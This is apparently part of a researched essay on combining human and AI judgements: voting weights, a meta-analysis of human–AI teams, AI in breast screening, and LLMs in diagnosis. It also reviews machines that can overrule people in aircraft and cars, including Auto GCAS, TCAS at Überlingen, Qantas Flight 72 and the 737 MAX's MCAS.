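People can also share errors with the machine. If automation bias leads one of the two people to adopt the machine's answer, that answer gets two of the three votes, and accuracy returns to 90% however well the other person works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result shows that seeing a machine's output can lead readers to repeat its mistakes. A designer who wants separate opinions has to collect them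 before anyone sees the others, and then keep people from abandoning good ones the way the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did.

A majority vote also ignores differences in ability. Someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and the machine's odds are 9 to 1. If both answers were equally likely to begin with and the errors are independent, the odds multiply. When both people say "diseased" and the machine says "healthy", the odds in favour of "diseased" are (4 × 4) to 9, or 64%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each voter with accuracy *p* should get a weight of

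*w* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Each person's weight, in log-odds, is 1.39, and the machine's is 2.20. Two people who agree outweigh the machine (2.77 against 2.20), so in this example the weighted vote gives the same results as a simple majority.

If the machine improves to 95%, its weight rises to 2.94, and its answer should stand even when both people disagree with it. A simple majority would be right 94.4% of the time, slightly less than the machine alone. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 94.1%, these two people can improve on it only if they know which cases they are unusually good at. A person who is 95% reliable on one kind of scan should get a weight of 2.94 on those scans, whatever their average accuracy.

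The 2021 review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* cites Garry Kasparov's account of chess novices who teamed up with a computer and outplayed masters as a classic example of what human-machine teams can do. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that a person would seldom improve on their moves.

The formula needs adjusting for medical screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and a missed cancer is worse than a needless follow-up. But weighing independent judgements also works in practice. Researchers have found that using a statistical rule to combine the separate judgements of people and AI can outperform both, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Results are less predictable when a person sees the machine's answer and then decides what to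 do with it.

### A hundred experiments on people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

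They used Hedges' *g* to put results from tasks as different as diagnosing disease and predicting house prices on one scale. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A *g* of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

| How people with AI compared | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
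| With whichever did better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The comparison with people alone matters most where the law or ethics require a person to decide, while the comparison with the better of the two matters where a hospital or company is free to use either or both. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by chance.

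A set of experiments with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is better alone. Participants identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Participants classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 95% of the birds, so participants achieved much of the possible gain.

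Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. On the hotel reviews, people did little better than chance and had little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

Giving people the last word also explains part of the pattern. People who ignored the AI completely would perform as they would alone, so they would do worse than the AI whenever it was better. That can explain the losses in those cases, but it can't explain why teams gained when people were better than the AI. To make those gains, people must have accepted good advice more often than bad.

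Wilson and colleagues take these results to suggest that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. But the losses are relative to the AI alone. People improved more over their own unaided work when the AI was better than they were (*g* = 0.74). The hotel participants gained 14 points from the AI, even though the AI would have done 4 points better without them. Involving people loses more performance relative to the AI alone when the model is stronger, but this evidence doesn't show that a stronger model makes the joint decision worse.

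The difference between decision and creation tasks is less certain. Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though its difference from the loss for decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks let people and AI divide the work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those experiments is too imprecise to show that dividing the work helps.

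The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4, so most of the AI in them was older and simpler than current language models. The experiments also varied widely, so an average of −0.23 could include large gains in some settings and large losses in others.

Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall. Berger and colleagues offer a reason in an August 2026 version of their re-analysis of the same 74 papers. In the typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Participants who never learn the right answers can't discover that the AI's explanations sound just as convincing when it is wrong.

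Only ten of the 74 papers gave participants such feedback. Where people got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better party alone (*g* = −0.31). Where they got both, it tended to do better (*g* = +0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast. Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs, such as radiology, where a doctor may not learn about a missed cancer for two years.

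### A computer pilot in a drone crew

Accuracy on separate cases doesn't measure how team members communicate, which is what Cooke studies. She and her colleagues tested this communication by making a computer program the pilot in their simulated drone crews, where it exchanged text messages with a human navigator and a human photographer. The program was a hand-built model of human thinking, with 2,459 rules written in a system called ACT-R, rather than a language model.

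The study compared 30 crews. Ten had the computer as pilot, ten had an ordinary participant, and ten had an experienced experimenter. Cooke presented the results in a 2019 talk, also called *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. Crews with the computer scored about as well as crews with an ordinary participant, though ten crews per group are too few to rule out a moderate difference. But the crews with the computer processed targets less efficiently, and their efficiency fell over time.

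The messages suggest why. The computer gave fewer updates on its status, and its crewmates had to ask for the same information repeatedly. Cooke described this as a failure to anticipate. The experienced pilots followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments, and their crews outperformed both other groups. How well one member communicates can thus improve or worsen the whole team's performance, even when that member flies competently.

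These missions were routine, but in a second experiment a hidden experimenter played the computer pilot so that the researchers could make it fail on cue. Crews overcame 65% of failures in which a display stopped working and 64% of those in which the pilot misunderstood a message. They overcame only 41% of simulated attacks, in which the pilot entered the wrong area while sending messages that sounded normal. With practice, crews got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings, and they trusted the pilot less as its failures accumulated.

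Language models can take part in much broader discussions. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI based on GPT-4. People working alone with AI produced ideas as good as those of pairs without it. Technical and commercial staff, who each favoured their own specialty without AI, proposed more balanced ideas with it. This fits the more favourable results for creation tasks. But the experiment measured what AI added to people's work, not what it would have produced alone. The AI also had no role of its own that others depended on, as the drone pilot did.

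### Breast screening

Breast screening lets researchers study how people and machines decide together when lives are at stake. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, a form of voting that predates AI. An AI system can replace one reader, join as a third, or decide how many people should read each mammogram.

ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study, tested the first two arrangements. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports that the study used version 1.1.6 of the program Insight MMG. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women for further tests, according to the introduction to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study.

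When the AI served as a third reader, the radiologists couldn't see its results, so their judgments stayed independent of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists met to discuss any scan with a high enough AI score, even if neither reader had flagged it. Screening with this third reader also outperformed the usual two readers. Unlike a majority vote, this rule lets a single flag start a discussion. That suits a disease that is rare and dangerous to miss, provided the radiologists can rule out the false alarms when they meet.

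The largest completed randomised trial, MASAI, took the third approach. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

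| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Counting them matters because a program could find many harmless growths while missing dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI support was no worse on this measure, within a 20% margin they had set in advance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval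 cancers to 18% more.

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some of those women, while others may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many women fell into each group. It also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it shows only that AI improved a human process.

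A Spanish trial went further and removed people from most readings. Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same scans from 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. One was the usual reading by two radiologists. In the other, the AI system Transpara 1.7 scored every scan from 1 to 10. It cleared nearly two-thirds of the women, those with scores of 1 to 7, without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the remaining scans.

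OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises a study in which an AI strategy cut the number of human readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the usual method. The AI strategy would also have called back 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or roughly 220 more women for the 30 extra cancers. That increase exceeded the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

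The two strategies missed partly different cancers. Of the 252 cancers that at least one of them found, the AI strategy alone found 54 and the usual reading alone found 24. The program had cleared 11 of those 24 without a human reading. Radiologists with AI support had read the scans for the other 13 and missed the cancers, so sending every scan to a person would not necessarily have caught all 24. Using both strategies on every scan would have found the most cancers, but it would have taken more work than the current system.

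A still larger trial has begun in the United Kingdom. EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, was recruiting by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will run for three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

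### Diagnosis with language models

Early results from language models in diagnosis were less encouraging. Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through up to six difficult written cases using their usual reference sources. A randomly assigned group could also use GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

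This is close to the first rule in the voting example, in which the person has the last word and the machine's advantage disappears. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, or held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The figure for GPT-4 alone also comes from a secondary analysis of a few written cases, where somebody had already selected the relevant facts that a doctor with a real patient would have to find.

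*Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but other trials in 2026 also bear on the question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an assistant that supports a physician during the consultation. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. After adjustment, the gain was about 12 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 3 to 23, though the patients were simulated. An assistant that works alongside the physician depends less on the physician knowing when to ask for help.

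The form of the advice may matter as much as its timing. In a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with advice from a language model did better overall than those without it. But the gains from the model's standard answer (5.0 percentage points) and from a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points) could each have been due to chance. A trial that tests only one format can therefore miss a benefit that the same model could provide in another.

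Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, tried to combine the evidence up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible studies. Doctors scored about 5 points higher on diagnosis and treatment planning when they used a language model, but this average came from two studies, and the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Doctors saved no time overall. The quality of their documentation improved, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a doctor did not always improve the result. Most of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence of how hard it is to combine people with AI than of what current models can do.

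In *Augmentation or erosion?*, José Daniel Sánchez suggests that AI helped more in screening because its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy can look again at a suspected polyp. In one colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, such prompts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a proposed diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as making one, so Bainbridge's doubts about human approval apply more strongly to such diagnoses.

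The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the screening trials mostly tested whether AI improved on people, while the disappointment over GPT-4 comes largely from comparing doctors' performance with that of the model alone. The trials also divided the work differently. In MASAI, the risk score determined, by a fixed rule, how many radiologists read each scan, so no individual had to judge how far to trust the score, whereas every physician in the GPT-4 trial had to make that judgement on every case. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the division of work by having a physician and a model diagnose each patient independently, and sending only their disagreements to a second physician.

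## What has happened where machines can already overrule people?

Some aircraft and cars have systems that move the controls without the operator's approval, so a pilot or driver can't always ignore them the way a doctor can ignore a screening program. Another system gives airline crews instructions that take precedence over those of an air traffic controller. Several of these systems have been used in aircraft for decades, so their record is more direct evidence about machine authority than any laboratory experiment.

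| System | Trigger | Action | Can the person cancel it? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance (F-16) | The predicted path meets the ground | Rolls level and pulls up | Yes, with an override | 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved |
| Collision-avoidance instructions (airliners) | Another aircraft is dangerously close to the predicted path | Tells the crew to climb or descend | Yes, because the crew flies the manoeuvre | Lower risk of mid-air collision; 71 deaths when one crew did not comply |
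| Automatic emergency braking (cars) | A crash ahead is imminent | Brakes | Usually, by steering or accelerating | About half as many front-to-rear crashes; some needless braking |
| Emergency autoland (small aircraft) | A button, or signs that the pilot can't fly | Flies to an airport and lands | Yes, by disconnecting it | First emergency landing in December 2025 |
| Airbus flight-envelope limits | A command would take the aircraft past a set limit | Holds the aircraft at the limit | Not with the stick | Decades of routine use; 119 people hurt on Qantas Flight 72 |
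| MCAS (Boeing 737 MAX, original version) | One sensor shows the nose too high | Pushes the nose down, repeatedly | Yes, with two switches | 346 deaths in two crashes |

### The F-16's last-second pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A tight turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot blacks out, and a pilot flying in cloud can lose sense of which way is up. *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin's account of its own Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

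Engineers tried warnings first. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why these were not enough. False alarms made pilots distrust them, an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented one may misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. Auto GCAS therefore acts by itself:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its motion and what the aircraft is capable of.
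2. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights.
3. If the path meets the ground, it waits until almost the last moment at which a pull-up would still work.
4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 *g*, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times normal weight. The roll comes first because pulling while upside down would steer the aircraft into the ground.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

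Pilots can switch the system off, and whether they tolerate it depends largely on the wait in the third step. To find out how long that wait should be, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The engineers then worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a takeover as premature and the moment when only the hardest possible pull-up will clear the ground. If that budget is 1.5 seconds, the system has to take over within those 1.5 seconds.

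The system can intervene late even when the aircraft is still high up. The aviation site Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot who lost control of an F-16 at about 17,000 feet. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 652 knots. At that speed, a vertical dive would cover the remaining height in eight seconds.

Lyons and colleagues list the system's three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to building open-source versions, gives an example that explains why avoiding the ground ranks last, even though it is the system's purpose. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on bad data could cause a crash.

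Some arithmetic supports this ranking. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommend borrowing the idea of a risk ratio from airliners' collision-avoidance systems. It can be written as

*R* = (*U* + *I*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of crashes expected without the system, *U* the number it fails to prevent and *I* the number it causes. Suppose there would be one crash per million flight hours without the system, and the system prevents 98% of them. Suppose also that it takes over needlessly once every 10,000 hours, and that one needless takeover in 1,000 ends in a crash. Then *U* is 0.02, *I* is 0.1 and *R* is 0.12, so most of the remaining danger comes from the system itself. If one needless takeover in 100 ended in a crash, *R* would be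 1.02 and pilots would be safer without it.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 development test flights without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, *n* successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, or one in 560 here. The tests were therefore reassuring, but they alone could not prove that failures would be extremely rare.

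Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same count in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026), as Israel prepares to fit the system to its own F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. The US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

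The manufacturer has an interest in these counts, but they are easier to believe than most claims of prevented accidents, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without the takeover. Lockheed Martin gives no matching count of needless takeovers, which is needed to calculate the risk ratio in service.

Auto GCAS can also be unavailable when a pilot needs it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 that crashed in South Korea after a partial power failure seconds into its flight. The failure disabled both Auto GCAS and the navigation unit that shows the pilot the aircraft's position relative to the horizon. A backup that depends on the same power and sensors as the pilot's instruments may fail when the pilot is most likely to become disoriented.

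Small civil aircraft are harder to protect because they can't climb away as steeply as a fighter. A system for them may need to choose between climbing straight ahead and climbing while turning left or right. In the 53 test flights that LeClair and colleagues drew on, an experimental version seldom took over needlessly, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. They conclude that the pilot must always be able to disconnect such a system.

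### Überlingen and the order to climb

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The crews do the flying, so TCAS has no takeover authority in the strict sense, but it can overrule the controller on the ground.

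On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them noticed this late and ordered the Tupolev to descend.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a descent | |
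| 38 | The crew starts to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS says "climb"; the crew keeps descending | TCAS says "descend"; the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

SKYbrary's *B752/T154 Skyguide Uberlingen Germany 2002 Legal Process Air Traffic Controller ATC*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, records that all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. On the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew was already obeying the controller's order, which had arrived seven seconds before the system's. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their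 right when it was to their left.

Either the controller or TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. The Boeing could have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended for the controller, or the Boeing could have descended while the Tupolev climbed for TCAS. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different authority. The crews lacked what Klein and his colleagues, writing about joint activity, call mutual predictability, which a shared rule would have given them.

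There was no clear international rule on whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller when the two conflicted. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, US regulations directed pilots to follow TCAS, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, did not address the question. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a blog account, adds that a TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably take that to mean that the controller came first.

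TCAS deserves priority over the controller mainly because it works faster and coordinates both aircraft directly. A controller sees radar positions that update only every several seconds, and has to give each order by voice. At Überlingen the controller was also working alone, with limited radar and telephone service. TCAS did not send him its instructions to the crews. To learn of them, he would have needed to catch the Boeing crew's radio call 13 seconds before impact, while he was busy with another aircraft.

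The German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS, but they put only part of the blame on the Tupolev's crew. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, received the widest criticism and accepted that its training and safety management had fallen short. Russia disputed part of the findings, arguing that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's orders to the Tupolev on the same frequency and could have avoided the collision.

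Two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard had already nearly collided over Japan in January 2001, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. The pilots avoided a collision only by manoeuvring at the last moment. In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the design allows "only one procedure" after such an instruction, which is to follow it.

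The FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, a plan for the successor to TCAS, describes TCAS as very successful in reducing the risk of mid-air collisions. Überlingen is consistent with that judgement, since the instructions from TCAS were correct, but the crews needed to know in advance whether those instructions took priority over the controller's.

### Automatic braking and emergency landing

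Automatic emergency braking has by far the largest record, because millions of cars have it. Radar or a camera tracks the road ahead, and the car brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that cars with only a warning hit the car in front 27% less often than similar cars with neither system, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking 50% less often.

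This comparison is useful because it separates systems that only warn the driver, who must still look up and brake in time, from systems that act on their own. A later analysis of pooled data from carmakers and the US government found a similar reduction of 49% in front-to-rear crashes. The systems protect pedestrians less well. In the Institute's data, pedestrian crashes fell by 27%, with no measurable benefit on dark roads without street lights.

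Needless braking is harder to measure because nobody files a crash report when a car brakes for a shadow and drives on. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after receiving 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason, or roughly one complaint per 6,000 cars. Some of the complaints described collisions. Most drivers who experience needless braking probably never complain, so the true rate must be higher, though not high enough to cancel the large fall in crashes.

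Emergency autoland gives a machine authority for much longer. A system made by the aviation electronics company Garmin chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lands and stops the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and the system took over and landed it near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed this, and King Air Magazine calls it the first confirmed activation in service.

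The two pilots were conscious throughout. According to Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, they were confused at first, then chose to monitor the system instead of disconnecting it, because flying conditions were complex. Meanwhile, the system broadcast that the crew was incapacitated, which AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* says was untrue.

The landing therefore shows that the system can land a real aircraft, but not yet how it performs when nobody aboard can correct it. Wrongly treating the pilots as unfit to fly was safer than the opposite mistake. Pilots who are short of oxygen can feel well while their judgement fails, so a system that wrongly treated them as fit could leave an aircraft with nobody able to land it. The mistake also mattered less because the pilots could disconnect the system.

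### Airbus and Boeing draw the line differently

Auto GCAS and autoland act rarely, but the flight-control computers in an Airbus run throughout every flight, because the pilot's stick sends commands to them and they move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft inside a flight envelope, a set of limits on how steeply it may bank, how hard it may pull and how high its nose may point relative to the airflow. For example, a pilot who holds the stick fully to the side can bank an A320 to 67 degrees but no further.

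Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, such as the 777, resist some of the pilot's commands but don't block them. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. This design follows Billings's principle of human command more closely than Airbus's, which lets the computer overrule the pilot in a short list of dangerous states.

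The main advantage of a hard limit is that a frightened pilot can use it without thinking. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. To escape from rising ground, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb possible without stalling, whereas a Boeing pilot has to find that limit by feel.

The usual argument for Boeing's approach is that pilots may someday need to exceed the limits the designers set. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive over the Pacific at about 5 *g*, twice the limit on an Airbus. The damaged aircraft landed safely. But the dive began after the aircraft rolled too far to one side, which an Airbus-style bank limit might have prevented. Accident rates don't show which approach is safer, because Airbus and Boeing fleets also differ in age, routes and airlines.

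Hard limits also depend on good data, and they can switch off without the pilots fully realising it. On 1 June 2009, the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced up over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* describes how a pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. In normal flight, the computers would have prevented the stall.

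Bainbridge had warned that an operator would have to take over when something was already wrong. Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers hand control back to a person when they don't know how to solve a problem, even if the person has no chance of solving it either. He proposed a computer that stays engaged whoever is flying and returns a task only when the pilot is ready for it. That could make the handover less surprising, but a computer that has lost its airspeed data may be unable to keep flying the aircraft.

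### The Qantas dive

A machine with authority over the controls can do harm even when it has several sensors and the crew is competent. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost 650 feet and threw passengers and crew into the ceiling. A few minutes later it dived again, losing about 400 feet. The dives injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously.

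Australia's transport safety investigators traced the dives to one of three units that measured the aircraft's motion and the air around it. The unit had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, including an angle of about 50 degrees between the wing and the airflow when the true angle was about two degrees. A real angle of 50 degrees would mean a deep stall, and the right response would be to lower the nose.

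The computers had a defence against such values. When one unit suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, long enough for an ordinary spike to pass. But this unit sent some of its spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a second spike was present when the waiting period ended, and the computers accepted it as real. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond.

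The captain soon regained control, partly because the false command was short, and landed at the nearest suitable airport. Airbus later changed the software. The investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, so the protection failed very rarely, but when it did, the pilot could not immediately overrule it. The aircraft had room to recover at 37,000 feet, but would not have had enough just before landing.

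### How the 737 MAX lost two aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tend to lift the nose when it is already high. To make the aircraft handle as certification rules required, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

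An early design of MCAS activated only when the plane had both a high nose angle and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended MCAS to slower flight, dropped the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, just over half the tail's full travel in that direction. The tail moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so one activation lasted about nine seconds. MCAS stopped if the pilot corrected it with the trim switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

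The aircraft carried two sensors for the nose angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so it could not detect a disagreement between them, unlike the computers on the Qantas aircraft. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On earlier 737s, pilots who reflexively pulled back on the control column stopped the motor that was pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled that cutoff for MCAS.

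On 29 October 2018, the left-hand sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty repair. The captain corrected the aircraft's nose-down movements more than 20 times, then handed control to his co-pilot, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard.

A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the tail's electric motor with two cut-out switches and flew on to their destination. The switches did stop MCAS, but the crew first had to recognise what was wrong. A false high angle reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and height. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds, but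 a congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines to use the cut-out switches, which turn off the electric motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so when a failed sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down shortly after take-off. They then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died in the crash. US and French investigators thought that the crew's handling of the problem MCAS had created, including leaving the engines at high power, also contributed to the crash.

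Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in 2020 compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it moves the tail only as far as a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots also receive training on it.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

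There are too few failures to calculate how much each design feature matters, and the original MCAS lacked several at once. The cases do show, for example, that a narrow task is not enough to make a system safe. MCAS had one of the narrowest tasks of all, moving one surface in one direction. Its errors were so dangerous because it pushed the nose down. An F-16 that pulls up needlessly at 5,000 feet annoys its pilot and wastes a few seconds, but the crew of an airliner whose nose is pushed down at that height may have less than a minute to recover.

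Redundant sensing distinguishes the systems better, though the number of sensors matters less than whether they can fail together. In November 2014, two of the three nose-angle sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the correct one. The aircraft's automatic protection then lowered the nose, and the plane lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later disabled the protection by switching off part of the air-data system.

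A system also needs a safe way to respond when its data may be wrong. Auto GCAS and the revised MCAS do nothing if they detect that their data is unreliable. That leaves the pilot unprotected, as on the F-16 in South Korea, but a pilot who is conscious and has working controls is usually safer with no help than with the wrong help. Airbus's computers are part of ordinary flying, so they can't always withdraw without disrupting it, and the crash of Air France 447 shows what may follow when they do withdraw.

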